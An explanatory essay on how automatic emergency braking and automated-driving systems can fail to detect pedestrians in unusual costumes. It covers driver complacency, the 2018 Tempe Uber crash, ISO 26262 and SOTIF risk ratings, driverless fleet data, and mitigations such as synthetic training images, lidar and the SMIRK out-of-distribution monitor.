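This is true only if drivers are equally attentive in both cars. Let d₀ be the chance that a driver without AEB fails to avert the collision, d₁ the same chance for a driver who has AEB, and m the chance that the system misses the person. If AEB prevents every collision with a person it detects, the chance of a collision is d₀ without AEB and m × d₁ with it. The pedestrian benefits as long as:

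d₁ ÷ d₀ < 1 ÷ m

The table uses assumed values for all three.

| | Ordinary clothes (m = 0.1) | Costume (m = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Collision without AEB (d₀ = 0.05) | 5% | 5% |
| Collision with AEB, driver equally attentive (d₁ = 0.05) | 0.5% | 4.75% |
| Collision with AEB, driver fails 20% more often (d₁ = 0.06) | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| Increase in driver failures that would cancel the benefit | Tenfold | About 5% |

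If drivers pay slightly less attention because they trust AEB, pedestrians in ordinary clothes still gain a great deal from it. But a pedestrian whom the system almost always misses gains so little that the drop in attention leaves that person worse off than if the car had no AEB.

Good evidence shows that people monitor reliable machines poorly. The US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reviews research on this effect, called automation complacency. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation crashes, and investigators found it in the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, so a more dependable system can make its operator less watchful. The Volvo and Tesla studies show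 a similar pattern in ordinary drivers.

But AEB gives drivers much less reason to stop watching the road than partial automation does. Partial automation continuously does part of the driving, so a driver who looks at a phone finds that the car stays in its lane. AEB does nothing on almost every trip, and the driver still has to steer. Drivers also don't trust every alert. Large and colleagues report that some drivers in the simulator seemed to ignore the earliest warnings and rely on their own judgement. Four out of five of those warnings were for pedestrians who never crossed.

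Crash data also suggest that drivers don't rely heavily on AEB. The 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes that IIHS found already includes the effect of any change in how people drove. AEB made no difference on unlit roads. If it rarely works there and its owners had become much less watchful, their cars should have hit more pedestrians on those roads than cars without it.

The unlit-road result makes strong reliance on AEB alone look unlikely, but it doesn't rule out slight reliance. AEB may prevent a few collisions in the dark and so hide a few that inattention causes, and drivers may trust it less at night. A 5% rise in driver failures would be very hard to detect in such data but would be enough to cancel the benefit for the costumed person in the table.

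### When driver and detector miss the same person

A collision requires both the detector and the driver to fail. Light and clothing affect both, so multiplying their average failure rates can again give the wrong answer. The general formula is:

P(both fail) = P(driver fails) × P(detector fails) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the two tend to fail in the same situations, and negative if one tends to fail where the other does well.

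Darkness makes the driver and the braking system more likely to fail together. At night, a driver takes longer to see a person in dark clothes, and many cameras also do worse. Bove (2022), in *One of the most important features of self-driving cars can fail*, reports on an IIHS test of 23 cars. At night, 12 of them earned only a basic rating or no credit, though eight of those 12 had earned one of the two top ratings in daylight.

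A driver can hardly overlook someone in a bright yellow, two-metre bird costume on a sunny street, but the detector may not recognise the outline. In the closest measured case, the IIHS track tests, reflective strips that help drivers see pedestrians did not make the Mazda slow down.

A detector can also fail in good light when the clothing is ordinary. Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang (2022), in *ADAS Vision Risk Assessment*, drove six cars at 64 km/h in bright sun towards an inflatable dummy in a shirt and jeans as it crossed their path. Three cars of one model neither alerted the driver nor braked in any of 120 runs. Three cars of another model detected the dummy in 122 of 123 runs but sounded an alert in only 37%. The researchers timed the dummy to just clear the car's path, so the first model's software may have correctly predicted no collision. If it did miss the dummy, a driver looking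 ahead could still have seen it easily.

The next table shows how much the overlap matters. All the failure rates are assumptions. Within each situation, the braking system and the driver fail independently, and each average weights its two situations equally.

| Situation | Driver fails | Detector fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes, daylight | 8% | 10% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary clothes, unlit road at night | 40% | 80% | 32% |
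| **Average over day and night** | 24% | 45% | 16.4%, against 10.8% if independent |
| Ordinary clothes, daylight | 8% | 10% | 0.8% |
| Bright costume, daylight | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| **Average over both kinds of clothing** | 6.5% | 50% | 2.65%, against 3.25% if independent |

Assuming that the detector and the driver fail independently gives a joint failure rate about a third too low when day and night are combined. When ordinary clothes and bright costumes are combined in daylight, the same assumption gives a rate about a fifth too high, because the driver does best with bright costumes, which the detector handles worst.

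The costumed person is still more than five times as likely to be hit as the person in ordinary clothes. A bright costume helps only if the driver is looking, and in this example 5% of drivers look away for too long whatever the pedestrian wears. A black costume on an unlit road is hard for the driver to see and may also be unfamiliar to the detector.

Drivers' reliance on automatic braking also links the two failures. If they look away because the car usually brakes on its own, they are more likely to be looking away when it fails to brake.

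### The collision in Tempe

In the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, the detector kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, and the operator was looking away. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street outside a crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car with an experimental automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it.

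The woman wore a dark coat, blue jeans and white shoes, not a costume. The case is evidence about unstable classification and inattention, but it doesn't show how a detector responds to unusual clothing.

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 71 km/h. The table follows the NTSB's timeline, which is based on the car's data and video of the operator. Lidar sensors measure distance with laser light.

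| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; class "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object; predicted to stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | "Vehicle", predicted to stay still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | "Vehicle", predicted to continue along the next lane | Looking down |
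| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and unknown | Looking down |
| 2.6 | "Bicycle", predicted to stay still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | "Bicycle", predicted to continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | "Bicycle" in the car's path; recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
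| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Operator's steering switches the system off | Starts to steer |

The sensors kept detecting the woman, but the software discarded her previous positions each time it reclassified her, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. It was also not designed to predict that pedestrians would cross outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian anyway.

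When the software finally detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and it expected the operator to take over in the meantime. After that second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the design did not allow hard braking just to soften an impact. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

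The operator's phone streamed a television show for the whole trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds straight. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds. The final glance lasted about 5 seconds and left her roughly one second to react, less than the 1.2-second reaction time in the costume timeline.

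An attentive driver would probably have avoided the collision or reduced its force. The NTSB calculated that such a driver had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start braking. That estimate is cautious because it subtracts the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, even though 2.1 seconds before impact the car was still about 40 m away and needed only about 21 m to stop. Darkness does not explain the operator's failure, because the street had lighting and, in a later test, a police officer driving slowly towards the site could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 194 m.

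Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and AEB, so the argument that a miss leaves the pedestrian no worse off also fails here. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its standard AEB active. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. In those 17, slowing the car gave her time to walk out of its path.

Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the car was travelling slightly faster than 69 km/h, the highest speed at which Volvo's system could respond to pedestrians. But a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research supports the simulation. The test used the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

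The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and too little protection against automation complacency. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, which removed the only other person who might have seen the woman in time.

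## How the same miss differs by automation level

The operator in Tempe was supposed to watch the road for the whole trip, as drivers must at SAE level 2 and below. From level 3 up, nobody in the car has to watch, although a level 3 driver must take over when asked. The same failure to detect a pedestrian can therefore be a minor weakness in a car whose driver is watching the road, but lead almost directly to a collision in a car where nobody is.

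The table compares cars at each automation level, all approaching the costumed pedestrian at 40 km/h. Each car fails to detect the pedestrian in 95% of conflicts, as in the earlier examples, and any AEB on board relies on the same detections. The chance that no human acts in time is an assumption throughout. The last column gives the miss rate at which each car would be as safe for this pedestrian as the level 0 car.

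| Level | Who must act | What prompts them | No human acts in time | Collision per conflict | Miss rate for the same risk as level 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, with AEB | The driver | Seeing the person | 5% | 4.75% | 95% |
| 1 | The driver | Seeing the person and noticing that the car holds its speed | 6% | 5.7% | 79% |
| 2 | The driver | Seeing the person and noticing that the car does not respond | 15% | 14% | 32% |
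| 3 | The system, or the driver on request | A request to take over, which does not come | 90% | 86% | 5.3% |
| 4 and 5 | The system | Its own detection, which fails | 100% | 95% | 4.75% |

A driverless car would have to detect this person about 19 times in 20 to match a level 0 car that detects them once in 20. Most driverless cars carry lidar as well as cameras and radar, so their real miss rate is probably well below 95%. Holding the miss rate at 95% across automation levels isolates the effect of removing the driver.

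### Levels 0 to 2: noticing that nothing happens

At level 0, an AEB miss matters only in the few conflicts where the driver fails to react. A driver who brakes in time never learns that the car did not detect the pedestrian.

Adaptive cruise control, a common level 1 feature, changes this slightly. A driver who is unsure about a figure at the kerb would normally lift their foot from the accelerator, which slows the car a little. With cruise control on, the car holds its speed until the driver presses the brake, and it may even speed up. If the car has been following another at 40 km/h and that car turns off, the system returns to its set speed because it detects nothing in the road ahead. If the set speed is 50 km/h, the chance of serious or fatal injury in a collision rises from 33% to 55% on the adult injury curve.

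At level 2 the car steers as well, and the driver has to judge whether it is about to respond. Suppose it usually slows for pedestrians at 3 m/s², which is firm but comfortable. To stop from 40 km/h, it must start braking about 21 m away. A driver who watches the road throughout but waits until that point, sees that the car isn't slowing and then takes 1.2 seconds to react will hit the person at about 11 km/h. To supervise safely, the driver has to brake before the system normally would, even on the many occasions when it would have stopped by itself.

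Some cars show detected road users on a screen. A pedestrian missing from the display would reveal the failure, but the driver has to look away from the road to check.

### Level 3: no request to take over

A level 3 system asks the driver to take over when it detects a fault or recognises that it is about to leave its operational design domain (ODD). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan et al., 2026) gives an example of such a check. At least five times a second, the software computes a confidence score for whether the car is inside its permitted area. If the score falls below 0.80, the software must alert the driver and start to slow the car within 100 milliseconds.

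The costumed pedestrian does not trigger a takeover request, because the car is where it should be, its sensors work, and its list of detected objects contains nobody on a collision course. The driver therefore goes on reading. In the table, the driver prevents a tenth of the collisions, and only by happening to look up.

An immediate request might not help much either. On the earlier timeline, the driver would have 2.9 seconds to look up, understand the situation and press the brake. Tesla drivers in the MIT study took about 3 seconds just to respond to a reminder to hold the wheel.

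Limits on where the system operates make up for some of this. On a motorway, a car using a traffic jam feature rarely encounters people in mascot costumes and often moves slowly, so the number of conflicts and the chance of injury, two of the four factors in the risk product, are both low. A level 3 feature for town streets would not have that protection.

### Levels 4 and 5: nobody has to watch

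At level 4 the system must also bring the car to a safe stop without help if something goes wrong. But missing a pedestrian does not trigger this fallback, just as it does not trigger a takeover request. It does not alert remote staff either if they look at a car's cameras only when the car requests help.

Level 4 operators can limit the danger by narrowing the operational design domain (ODD), for example by keeping their cars off residential streets on Halloween evening. A level 5 car has no such restriction by definition, so its detector would have to recognize pedestrians in costume anywhere a human could drive, including near carnivals, theme parks and costume parties.

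### How ISO 26262 counts the driver

Vehicle safety standards describe the driver's role in terms of controllability, which is how likely the driver or others are to avert harm once a hazard has arisen. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). The combination gives either an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest, or a rating of QM (quality management), which means the carmaker's ordinary quality processes are enough.

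These are the ratings at S3, the class for life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive, from the full table that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce:

| Exposure | C1: simply controllable | C2: normally controllable | C3: difficult or impossible to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: very low | QM | QM | ASIL A |
| E2: low | QM | ASIL A | ASIL B |
| E3: medium | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C |
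| E4: high | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |

In the full table, the rating depends on the sum of the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. One step in controllability therefore counts as much as one step in severity or exposure.

Suppose an analyst rates a collision with a pedestrian S3 for severity, because an impact at 40 km/h can kill, and E2 for exposure, because the situation is uncommon. If nearly every driver would brake in time, controllability is C1 and the overall rating is QM. If the driver is reading or there is no driver, controllability is C3 and the rating is ASIL B, even though the pedestrian and the detector are the same. The pedestrian's own chance of jumping clear also counts towards controllability, but a bulky suit with a small eye opening is unlikely to improve that chance.

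Rating AEB is more complicated because the system is needed only when the driver has not reacted. An analyst can account for this in two ways. The first is to rate all conflicts together, including the majority that the driver resolves, for example as E3 and C1. The second is to rate only the rarer conflicts in which the driver has failed, for example as E1 and C3. At S3, both give ASIL A. Combining the second approach's low exposure with the first's good controllability would count the driver's reactions twice and reduce the rating to QM.

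Reliance on the driver also affects which error designers work hardest to prevent. Abbaspour and colleagues list some kinds of unintended braking under ASIL C and certain kinds of unwanted deceleration under ASIL D. A driver can brake when the car fails to, but can do little if the car brakes suddenly in front of a lorry. Designers therefore have reason to set a high confidence threshold for braking in cars with drivers, which makes the system more likely to miss people in costumes. Without a driver, a failure to brake can be just as uncontrollable as sudden braking.

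### Why a costume miss belongs to SOTIF

Strictly, missing a costumed pedestrian falls under ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), rather than ISO 26262, because nothing in the car is broken. ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver watching a film while a level 2 system steers.

The test for whether a hazard needs further study is much stricter here. In the worked example by Abbaspour and colleagues, engineers must assess the remaining risk whenever severity and controllability are both above zero. (Elsewhere in the paper they write "or" instead of "and", but "and" seems right because an event that cannot hurt anyone is hardly a hazard.) Exposure plays no part in this test, which matters for costumes because their rarity would keep the ISO 26262 rating low.

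Exposure comes back in when engineers decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a limit of one undesired event per million kilometres. On the Halloween street described earlier, with 20 conflicts per million kilometres and a miss rate of 50%, the result depends on the driver and on which kilometres the engineers count:

| Case | Collisions per million km | Compared with the example limit |
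|---|---|---|
| Driver fails in 5% of conflicts, Halloween streets only | 0.5 | Half |
| No driver, Halloween streets only | 10 | Ten times |
| No driver, average over 15,000 km of which 5 km are such streets | 0.003 | One three-hundredth |

A driverless car could therefore average well below the limit over a year while exceeding it tenfold on the one evening that matters. Engineers can avoid this by dividing the overall limit into targets for each class of scenario, as Abbaspour and colleagues describe, but only if costumed pedestrians are given their own class.

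The principles behind such limits differ in what they require for a rare group. One requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. Another, called positive risk balance, requires the benefits to outweigh any new risks. A fleet that halves pedestrian collisions could satisfy both even if it hit every person in a mascot costume who crossed in front of it. A third principle requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, so the manufacturer would still have to improve costume detection if it could do so at reasonable cost, even if the overall collision rate were already low.

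### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for the detector

SOTIF analysis can identify the hazard, but it does not specify how many pictures of mascots engineers should collect. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, extends the two standards to components that use AI. As Abbaspour and colleagues summarise it, engineers derive safety requirements for the AI system, link each one to requirements for the training and test data, check the trained system against them, and monitor it in use. If they modify the system, they must approve it again before release.

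For costumes, the chain might start with a requirement to detect a person in a full-body suit at 30 m in daylight. The data requirement would then specify which suit shapes the images must include and how many of each. If the detector missed inflatable dinosaurs, engineers could trace the failure to a shortage of such images.

Abbaspour and colleagues derive requirements in a similar way for software that checks whether a car is inside its permitted area. One requirement limits the difference in accuracy between urban, suburban and rural areas, and between dry and wet roads, to 2%. Applied to clothing, the same limit would rule out a detector that finds 99% of people in ordinary clothes and 20% of people in costumes. The engineers would first have to treat clothing as a category and test enough costumed people to measure the difference. They would also need a suitable measure because, as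 Mori and colleagues point out, common accuracy measures, like the training loss, don't account for how serious a confusion is.

Missed detections are easier to find when the car has a driver. If the driver brakes hard when the software has detected nothing, the car can record the mismatch, and engineers can check the images for a missed person. A driverless car that narrowly passes someone in a mascot costume leaves no such record.

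### Whether a supervising driver justifies a QM rating

Abbaspour and colleagues, four engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, argue that a QM rating can hide a SOTIF hazard. They say companies often take QM to mean that a component is irrelevant to safety and leave it out of further analysis. At level 2, the rating may depend on the analysts' expectation that the driver will step in.

Their worked case concerns a feature that allows hands-off driving on certain motorways. A car is on a similar road beside a motorway, outside the feature's operational design domain (ODD). The software wrongly locates the car on the motorway and offers the feature, and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits a vehicle or other object. The fault analysis rates severity S2, exposure E2 and controllability C2, which gives QM, because the driver is responsible for using the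 feature in the right place. The SOTIF analysis assigns the same severity and controllability but requires an assessment of the remaining risk.

This shows that the same event can be QM under one standard and still need attention under the other. The engineers assume for the example that the remaining risk exceeds the limit, and they give no data on how often such events occur or how many companies misread QM. The QM rating also depends on the event's low exposure, as well as on the driver. Even if the event were rated uncontrollable (C3), it would reach only ASIL A.

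The costumed pedestrian is easier to notice than the mistake in this case, but the driver has less time to do so. Anyone looking ahead can see a two-metre bear costume, while a driver may not know exactly where a feature's permitted area ends. The pedestrian crosses in under four seconds, whereas the driver of the hands-off car may have minutes to notice the mistake.

Analysts have good reasons to count on the driver. In the comparison of levels, the driver prevents 95% of the collisions that the level 0 car would otherwise cause by failing to detect the person. If analysts ignored this, ordinary AEB would need much stricter and more expensive development, fewer cheap cars might have it, and pedestrians in general would probably be worse off.

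Analysts rate controllability during development, but drivers' habits can change afterwards, as they did in the month-long studies of partial automation. A rating that was fair for a new owner may be too optimistic a few weeks later. Hands-off driving makes this worse because it removes a physical task that keeps the driver involved.

At level 0, AEB gives drivers little reason to stop watching the road, so it is reasonable to assume they can act as a safeguard. At level 2, the carmaker should have to support that assumption with data on how its own customers behave. From level 3 upwards, the assumption no longer holds. At every level, the driver's presence affects the size of the remaining risk but doesn't justify skipping the SOTIF analysis.

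### The Risk Chain Model and its driverless bus

*RCModel, a Risk Chain Model for Risk Reduction in AI Services* (Matsumoto and Ema, 2020) considers the whole service instead of rating components. It divides the causes of a risk into three layers: the AI system, the company that provides the service, and its users. Analysts write down a scenario, mark the factors in each layer that contribute to it, and connect them in the order they take effect. They then choose a control for each of the most important links, since no single control is likely to be enough. The University of Tokyo's guide to the method, *リスクチェーンモデル（RCModel）ガイド* (Institute for Future Initiatives, 2021), adds that an AI model that performs well at first can fail when its environment changes.

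Neither *Risk Assessment & Control Coordination for AI services* (2022), from the Institute for Future Initiatives, nor the page of the institute's *AI Service and Risk Coordination Study Group* covers a pedestrian in an unusual costume. Both use the example of a company that screens job applications with AI, and the page also lists fictional case studies on subjects such as unstaffed shops and power line inspection. The driverless bus example in the 2022 document is much closer, though it does not mention clothing.

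The bus follows a fixed route through a town at an average of about 20 km/h. It carries a staff member, and others monitor it remotely. Of its 14 risk scenarios, two could accommodate a missed pedestrian:

| Layer | Dangerous driving and traffic accidents | Changes in the road environment |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Accurate prediction, collision prevention using sensors, a link to support staff when the system detects a hazard, manual operation, recorders | Training on adversarial cases, a robust model, collision prevention using sensors, recorders |
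| Service provider | A definition of dangerous driving, support for each bus, manual driving by staff, investigation, improvement, disclosure | Sensor maintenance, checks on wrong decisions, improvement |
| Users | An alert button for passengers | None |

The second scenario concerns weather, road conditions and noise in the data. A costume has a similar effect on the detector, but someone working through that list might not think of it. Training on adversarial cases, inputs that make a network fail, would help only if developers included costumes.

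If the bus does not recognise a costumed person who steps in front of it, several of these controls fail together. The prediction model has no person whose path it can predict, and the system does not call the support staff because it has not detected a hazard. Recorders and investigations can only help protect later pedestrians. Three safeguards remain: the staff member on board, the passengers' alert button, and collision prevention, if its sensors can register an obstacle without recognising a person.

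Time is short even at this speed. The pedestrian again takes 3.6 seconds to reach the middle of the vehicle's path. If the bus brakes at 0.3 g to protect standing passengers and the staff member reacts in 1.2 seconds, the staff member can look away for about 1.5 seconds after the pedestrian's first step. If a passenger must first notice the danger and press the button, taking another 1.2 seconds, only about 0.3 seconds remain, so the button is more useful when a passenger feels ill than when a pedestrian is in the road.

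The model helps here because analysts using it have to identify what triggers each safeguard. But it has no layer for people outside the service. In the bus case, the users are passengers, and the only outsiders with a safety task are other drivers, who can sound their horns. A pedestrian whom the bus may hit appears only as part of the scenario. *Complex accident, clear responsibility* (2023) instead uses the model after autonomous driving accidents, to divide responsibility among the parties involved.

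### What driverless fleets have recorded

Real driverless cars have a much better record with pedestrians than the 95% in the comparison of levels might suggest. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's researchers found that the company's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian than the estimate for human drivers over the same distance. The cars had driven those 56.7 million miles with no one at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin by January 2025.

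The comparison comes from Waymo and depends on how well the estimate for human drivers matches the streets where its cars drove. The data also predate newer software and Waymo's expansion to other cities. They cover only Waymo's cars, which use lidar, radar and many cameras, so they provide little evidence about driverless cars with fewer sensors.

The study groups crashes by type and does not record what the pedestrians wore. As with the crash average for AEB, even a complete failure with costumed pedestrians could go unnoticed. If human drivers hit the pedestrian in 5% of conflicts, and driverless cars hit every costumed pedestrian but met one in only 1 of every 10,000 conflicts, the reduction would still be 91.8%.

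Data from Halloween alone would not settle the matter quickly either. If 2,000 driverless taxis each drove 50 km on streets full of trick-or-treaters, the fleet would have about two conflicts that evening at the assumed rate of 20 per million kilometres. Avoiding both collisions would still be compatible, by the usual 5% standard, with hitting the costumed person in up to 78% of conflicts.

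## What can reduce the risk, and what each measure costs

Engineers can lower the chance that a camera-based detector misses a pedestrian by adding other sensors, as Waymo does, training the detector on more unusual images, or checking its output with a second program. Monitoring the driver's gaze lowers the chance that no human acts, and limiting the car's speed reduces the harm if a collision happens anyway. All of these measures add expense, computing time or inconvenience, and anything that makes a car brake on weaker evidence also makes it brake more often when it doesn't need to.

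### Putting costumes into the training data

If a detector misses pedestrians in costume because it trained on too few examples, engineers can collect more. Google made an early attempt at Halloween in 2015, when it invited costumed children to walk around its parked cars. The Christian Science Monitor's *How kids in Halloween costumes help improve Google's self-driving cars* (2015) quotes the company as saying that the event gave its sensors and software extra practice at recognising children "even when they're in odd costumes". Because the cars were parked, the recordings could show costumes from many angles but not a child running out in front of a moving car. If 64 children had come, engineers would have needed all of them to measure the share of costumed children detected to within about ten percentage points, leaving none for training.

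Engineers can now use image generators to add rare sights to training images without finding them first. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and used the image generator Stable Diffusion to paint 90 kinds of them into real road photographs. Another model drew a rectangle around each painted object and discarded failed attempts. This produced 10,702 images with 15,604 unfamiliar objects, and they trained ordinary detectors to put all the unfamiliar objects into one extra class.

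They then tested one such detector on real photographs of obstacles on roads. Adding the painted objects to its training raised the number of obstacles it found from 142 of 557 (25.5%) to 474 (85.2%). False positives also rose, from 144 to 471, so about half of the detections were wrong in both cases. On a second set of photographs, the share of obstacles found rose from 28.7% to 64.6%, and false positives fell by a third. On a third set, taken from the web, the share found dropped slightly, from 60.9% to 57.3%, but false positives fell from 6,772 to 1,222. Accuracy on ordinary pedestrians fell by about one point.

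The detector also seems to have learned something more general than 90 shapes. When Ilyas and colleagues removed the 20 kinds of object that also appeared in the test photographs, its scores fell by at most 1.5 points. That is encouraging for costumes, but the painted objects were things like animals and household items, not people in costume.

Engineers could use the same technique to paint mascot suits over pedestrians in images and keep the label "pedestrian". They would have to check the results carefully, because the generator sometimes redrew the car it was supposed to replace. The equivalent error with costumes would be an image of a real bear labelled "pedestrian".

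### Detecting an obstacle without naming it

A car can stop for an obstacle without identifying it. A lidar that measures distance every 0.2 degrees, horizontally and vertically, records about 180 points on a figure 2 m tall and 1 m wide at a distance of 30 m. Software can group these points and treat them as an obstacle because they rise well above the road surface. A driverless car may therefore stop for a person in a dinosaur suit whom its camera software cannot classify.

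Two cameras mounted side by side can also measure distance. A nearby object appears in slightly different positions in the two images, and the size of this shift gives the distance:

distance = focal length × camera spacing ÷ shift

With two cameras 20 cm apart and a focal length of 2,000 pixels, an object 30 m away shifts by 13.3 pixels between the two images. A one-pixel error changes the distance estimate by about 2.4 m at 30 m and by more than 10 m at 60 m. The software must find matching points in both images, so the distance to a patterned costume is easier to measure than the distance to a plain white one.

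Radar measures distance and speed directly but gives only a coarse outline. Occupancy models divide the space around the car into small blocks and use a neural network to estimate whether something fills each one. Engineers can train the network on lidar measurements instead of named objects, so it doesn't need to classify a shape as a person or a dog. It can still make mistakes on shapes unlike those in its training data.

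All of these methods also detect harmless things such as steam, spray, leaves and plastic bags. If the car braked for every group of lidar points, it would stop constantly, so software discards groups that are small, sparse or short-lived. A mascot is too large and solid to resemble a plastic bag for long, so lidar should help more with costumes than with small debris. But most ordinary cars have no lidar, and adding it raises their price.

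### When the car finds the person but misjudges the movement

A car must predict where an obstacle will go as well as detect it. In Tempe, lidar detected an unknown object 5.2 seconds before impact, but the software predicted that it would stay still. A car can avoid that error by tracking every object, even one it can't identify, and predicting that it will continue on its measured course. This works less well for a person standing at the kerb, who isn't moving yet. Software that recognises a pedestrian can slow the car in case the person steps out, but there is little reason to slow for an unknown object that looks like a bollard.

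Loose parts of a costume can also distort the measured speed. If a flapping wing moves the centre of the point group by 10 cm between two measurements a tenth of a second apart, it adds 1 m/s to the apparent speed of a person walking at 1.4 m/s. Averaging over more measurements removes most of this error but takes time.

Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting What Matters*, replaced classes such as "car" and "pedestrian" with just two, "harmful" and "harmless". They calculated a danger zone in front of the car that was about as wide as the lane and turned with the steering. Its length was the distance the car would travel in two seconds at its current speed, plus a minimum safe distance. Any object sufficiently inside the zone counted as harmful. They trained a lidar and camera detector on these labels in a driving simulator, then added 11 kinds of object that it had not been trained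 on, including barrels, hay bales and cardboard boxes.

Average precision is a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. For harmful objects, the detector scored 0.79 on familiar scenes and 0.715 on scenes that included the new objects. The drop is modest, but none of the new objects was a person.

The danger zone also does not account for where an object is heading. In the costume scene, if the lane is 3.5 m wide, the pedestrian enters the zone only 1.26 seconds before reaching the middle of the car's path, when a car travelling at 40 km/h is 14 m away. The car can still stop on the dry test surface, where it needs 10.6 m, but on the slippery road it would hit the person at about 30 km/h. Taha and colleagues present the zone as a first, simplified measure of danger. A version that included the object's speed could start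 braking earlier.

### Thermal cameras

Thermal cameras record heat instead of reflected light, so they work without headlights or street lamps, and glare from reflective strips does not affect them. They should help most on unlit roads, where pedestrian AEB has shown no benefit in crash data.

Thermal cameras may help less with costumes. A thick foam or fur suit insulates the wearer, so its outer surface can be close to air temperature. The camera might then record only a warm patch at the face opening or the hands. A thin outfit would hide much less of the wearer's heat. The software that interprets thermal images also has to be trained, so engineers would have to collect a second set of costume images for it.

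### SMIRK, a monitor that rejects unfamiliar people

Engineers can add an out-of-distribution monitor instead of improving the detector. The monitor is a program that estimates whether an input resembles the training data. The car's response to a warning matters as much as the monitor's accuracy. In one published pedestrian-braking system, a warning from the monitor cancels the braking.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built that system, SMIRK, in a simulator and released it as open-source software, together with a full written argument for its safety (*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, 2022). It works only on a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h and with at most one pedestrian. When its radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than 4 seconds, a camera-based detector checks whether the object is a pedestrian. If so, the image goes to a "safety cage" before the car may brake.

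The main part of the cage is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The software compares the n pixel values x of the original with the values y of the copy:

error = ((x₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²) ÷ n

If the error exceeds 0.004, the cage rejects the detection and the car does not brake. One rejection is final, even if later images of the same object look normal.

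Borg and colleagues' hazard analysis rated needless braking as much harder for a driver to control than a missed pedestrian. They therefore set the detector's confidence threshold at 0.448 to limit false positives, and added the cage to remove more of them.

The detector was trained on three simulated adults in casual or business clothes. An independent team then tested it on three figures that were not in its training data: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. The test also included cubes and pyramids.

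| | Detector alone | With the safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| False positives within 80 m | 330 | 23 |
| Images with a missed pedestrian within 50 m | 165 | 2,927 |
| Missed images of the businesswoman, all distances | 74 | 87 |
| Missed images of the child, all distances | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Missed images of the construction worker, all distances | 54 | 2,600 |

The cage rejected every cube and pyramid, but 92% of the extra misses were images of the construction worker. His clothes differed most from the training data, so he is the nearest equivalent to a person in a costume.

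Overall, the system still met the requirements, missing 3.2% of pedestrians within 50 m when the limit was 7%. But all the extra misses occurred within that distance. The simulated scenarios were the same for all three figures, so each should account for about a third of the images in that range. If so, the system missed the construction worker in about 9% of those images, which is above the limit.

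These failures did not affect the simulated driving tests. The car faced a pedestrian on a collision course in 25 scenarios, four of them with the construction worker. It braked as soon as the time to collision fell below 4 seconds, and it avoided a collision in 23 scenarios. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 m away. The car never braked for a cube, cone or other simple shape.

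The cage checks only objects at least 10 m away. At shorter distances the rebuilding error did not reliably separate pedestrians from cylinders, probably because few training images showed anything so close. Borg and colleagues compared several cut-offs and chose 10 m as a compromise between accuracy and how much of the approach the cage covers. At 40 km/h a car needs about that distance to stop on a dry road, so the cage is active for nearly all of the time when braking could prevent the collision. If a person first appears closer than 10 m, only the detector has to recognise them.

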